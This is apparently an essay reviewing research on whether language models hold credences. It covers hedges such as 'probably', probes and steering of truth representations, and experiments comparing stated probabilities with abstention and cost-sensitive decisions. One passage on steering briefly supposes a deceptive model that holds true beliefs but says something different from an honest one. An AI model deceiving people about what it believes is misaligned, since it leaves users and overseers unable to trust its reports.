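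Keeling and Street think that when researchers attribute confidence to a language model, they generally mean it literally, and in the mentalist sense. Researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, not just in which word comes next, which suggests that "The model is 75% confident" isn't shorthand for a token probability. Many also say they want honest models, and recognise that a model could give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. This suggests they care where the number comes from, not only whether it is useful. Keeling and Street add that a behaviourist would cite consistent choices as evidence, whereas researchers cite reports and repeated answers. This last argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because researchers also use bets and abstention.

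Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that finds its way around a maze described in text may be keeping track of how likely various layouts are, or it may have picked up patterns in how people describe mazes. Probes can use a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones better than chance. But a probe would also succeed if the activations encoded something like wishes that happened to correlate with the truth, and even activations that mark statements as true may not encode how confident the model is in them.

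Keeling and Street are most doubtful about the methods for measuring credence. A single report is sampled at random, so it may differ from the model's credence by chance. Sampling consistency depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 70% and 30% at the standard temperature of 1, the first answer's share rises to 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 60% at 2, although the model's weights stay the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and allowing every token to be drawn, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting shares a reliable sign of credence.

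Token confidence is hard to interpret when the answer is a hedge. Asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model might give 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably". The second figure measures how likely the model is to write "probably", but the word itself also expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. Counting "probably" as seven-tenths of a yes would give 0.70 + 0.12 × 0.70, or about 78%. But this assumes that a 12% chance of writing a word is a 12% share of belief, which would need to be shown.

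Herrmann and Levinstein are more hopeful about finding beliefs inside a model, partly because they doubt that bets and payments work on models. They propose four standards for a belief-like representation, and a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires an internal representation to mark mostly true statements as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and not change with phrasing. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes were probably detecting something other than truth.

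Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that models don't, as the pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. This would fit the view that a model has a separate state for each context.

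The remaining standard is use, meaning that the model draws on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it determines its output. A probe cannot establish this, because the activations it reads may contain information that the model never uses. Researchers have to change the representation and check how the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the representation as a belief. Such tests are harder to design in general because the effect of a belief depends on the model's aims. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

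To explain a mismatch between a model's words and choices, researchers would need to test whether the model uses the same representation for both. They could push its representation of "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" towards false in small steps. If one belief drives both, the model's wording should weaken from "definitely" to "possibly", and at some point the model should start to withhold the answer in the quiz. If only the wording changed, the representation would guide what the model says but not what it chooses. Pal and colleagues ran a similar steering experiment, but they steered with patterns for keeping or changing an answer, not for truth, and did not look at hedges.

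### What a hedge commits the speaker to

A speaker can hedge sincerely without stating a probability. On one account, "probably Fincher" reports the speaker's credence, as "I have a headache" reports a pain. On another, it expresses the credence without describing it, as a groan expresses pain. Either way, a sincere and careful speaker's hedges should match their betting odds. A third account treats the hedge as a weaker commitment to the claim, which makes the speaker less answerable for it.

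The word "probably" can have more than one of these functions. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) contrast two conversations about a party. If someone asks "Who probably left?", then "Jane probably left" is a claim about likelihood, and a listener can dispute it by saying it's highly improbable. If someone asks "Who left?", the same sentence can be a hedged claim that Jane left, and a listener would dispute it by saying only Jack did. Asking a model who directed *Fight Club* is like asking "Who left?", so "probably" in its answer can hedge a claim about who directed the film.

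Benton and van Elswyk argue that a flat assertion represents the speaker as knowing what they say, while a hedge represents them as being in a weaker position. The weaker the position, the less responsibility the speaker takes on. Part of their evidence is that "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, but "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds strange, because a speaker who knows has no reason to hedge. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk similarly says that speakers signal knowledge by default and that a hedge overrides this signal.

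Their account combines expression with commitment because they doubt that commitment alone is enough. On theories that treat assertion purely as taking on a duty, such as a duty to defend the claim, what the speaker reveals about their own position is only a side effect. It is then hard to see why revealing a weaker position should reduce the duty.

If hedges mark reduced responsibility, a sincere hedge can differ from the speaker's betting odds. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million may say "it's probably lost" before hearing the result, because she doesn't know that it has lost and doesn't want to vouch for it. But she is 99.9999% sure, and if she cared only about expected money, she would sell the ticket for a millionth of the prize. Her "probably" is sincere, but a reader who took it to mean 70% would badly misjudge how she will bet. Similarly, a model could be 95% sure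 about Fincher, hedge because it cannot vouch for the answer, and submit it in the quiz without inconsistency.

Some philosophers reject the idea that people must know something to assert it without hedging, and argue that people may properly assert things they consider less than 50% likely. For example, a fan asked who will win a race between eight horses might just name the favourite, even if they think its chance of winning is below 50%. If these philosophers are right, it is a mistake to score every unhedged answer as a claim of near-certainty, as researchers often do when they measure faithfulness.

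A language model has no reputation or licence to lose, but it learned to write from people who have them. It may hedge more about medicine and law than about films because doctors and lawyers do, even where it is equally sure. Researchers could check this by choosing medical and film questions that the model answers equally consistently when sampled repeatedly, then comparing its hedges and bets. If the model hedged more on the medical questions but bet the same way, its hedges would reflect how much responsibility people bear for what they say on a subject, rather than how probable the model takes its answer to be. Users would still have reason to heed the hedges, since van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that hedging also changes what a hearer is entitled to believe.

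This defence does not apply to stated confidence. If a model is asked how likely it is to be right and answers "70%", that answer is a claim about a probability. Most of the experiments that found a mismatch used numerical answers like this.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

When a model states one probability and then chooses as if it had another, its probability may have changed in between. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separated such changes from bad decision-making. They tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They first asked each model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone, and averaged the answers. In a new session, they gave the model the same evidence along with the costs of each kind of mistake, and asked for a probability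 and a decision in one reply.

In one case, a model decides whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. The penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 9.1%. Suppose the model first gives a probability of 5% and later offers support. If it now gives 20%, the decision is right for the new probability, but the probability rose by 15 points when only the stakes had changed. If it still gives 5%, the probability is stable but the decision is wrong. Comparing only the first probability with the decision would not distinguish these two cases.

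Some movement is just chance. If single answers have a standard deviation $\sigma_A$ without the costs and $\sigma_C$ with them, a model with a stable belief will still show an average gap of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_A^2/5}$$

which is nearly 9 points if both standard deviations are 10 points. The researchers therefore looked for movement beyond this level.

The small models failed in both ways. They shifted their probabilities once payoffs appeared, and they acted against the probability they gave in the same reply. The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the best action for each. This made the models much more coherent, even on subjects and descriptions of the costs that they had not seen in training. This transfer suggests they learned a general procedure, not just a set of phrases. It doesn't show that a belief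 guided their choices before training, because the training may have created that connection.

In the diagnosis results of Yamin, Tang and colleagues, a model's choices helped to tell who was ill among patients to whom it had given the same probability. Bad decision-making cannot explain this, because misapplying a probability adds mistakes to the choices but no information about the patients. The result suggests either that the model has a single belief and reports it badly, or that a separate state lies behind its choices.

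Bad reporting explains the RiskEval results less well. If the model had beliefs but described them badly, it should still have abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, unless it was almost certain of every answer, but its abstention rate hardly changed.

GPT-5-nano's results on GPQA are better evidence of a model having a belief but acting on it badly, because its stated probabilities were fairly accurate but it answered almost every question. The models in Moon's study mostly failed to apply a threshold even when told the probability of being right, so small models may lack the skill. GPT-5 with high reasoning could apply a probability it was shown, so if it acts badly on its own beliefs, the more likely reason is that it doesn't use them when choosing.

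The case for separate, context-bound states is strongest where reasoning changes a model's answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior*, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate lines of reasoning about each case, then gave a probability several times after each one. The line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a given case. Probabilities and decisions also generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. Experimenters who ask for confidence in one session and a choice in another may therefore be comparing two different beliefs. If the mismatch vanished whenever the confidence report and the choice followed the same reasoning, that would support context-bound states. However, one hidden number predicted 16 answers as well as two hidden numbers did, which counts against such states, at least for capable models and short questions.

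The same experiment makes it harder to explain everything by learned habits. The patient's record was the same for every line of reasoning, so it cannot explain why the probability and the decision varied together. A sceptic could reply that both followed from the written reasoning, which might include a sentence like "kidney disease seems unlikely". Moon's abstention results fit the sceptic's view better, because the models responded far more to one line about the form of the reply than to the penalty.

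Suppose an intervention made a model's hedges express less confidence and lowered the prices it would pay for bets by a matching amount, even on kinds of bet it had never trained on. That would be strong evidence against the view that the model has only habits. If researchers could change the hedges and the prices independently, a mentalist would have little reason to say that a single credence lay behind both. An interpretivist might still attribute a single credence to the unaltered model if that credence predicted what the model went on to say and do.
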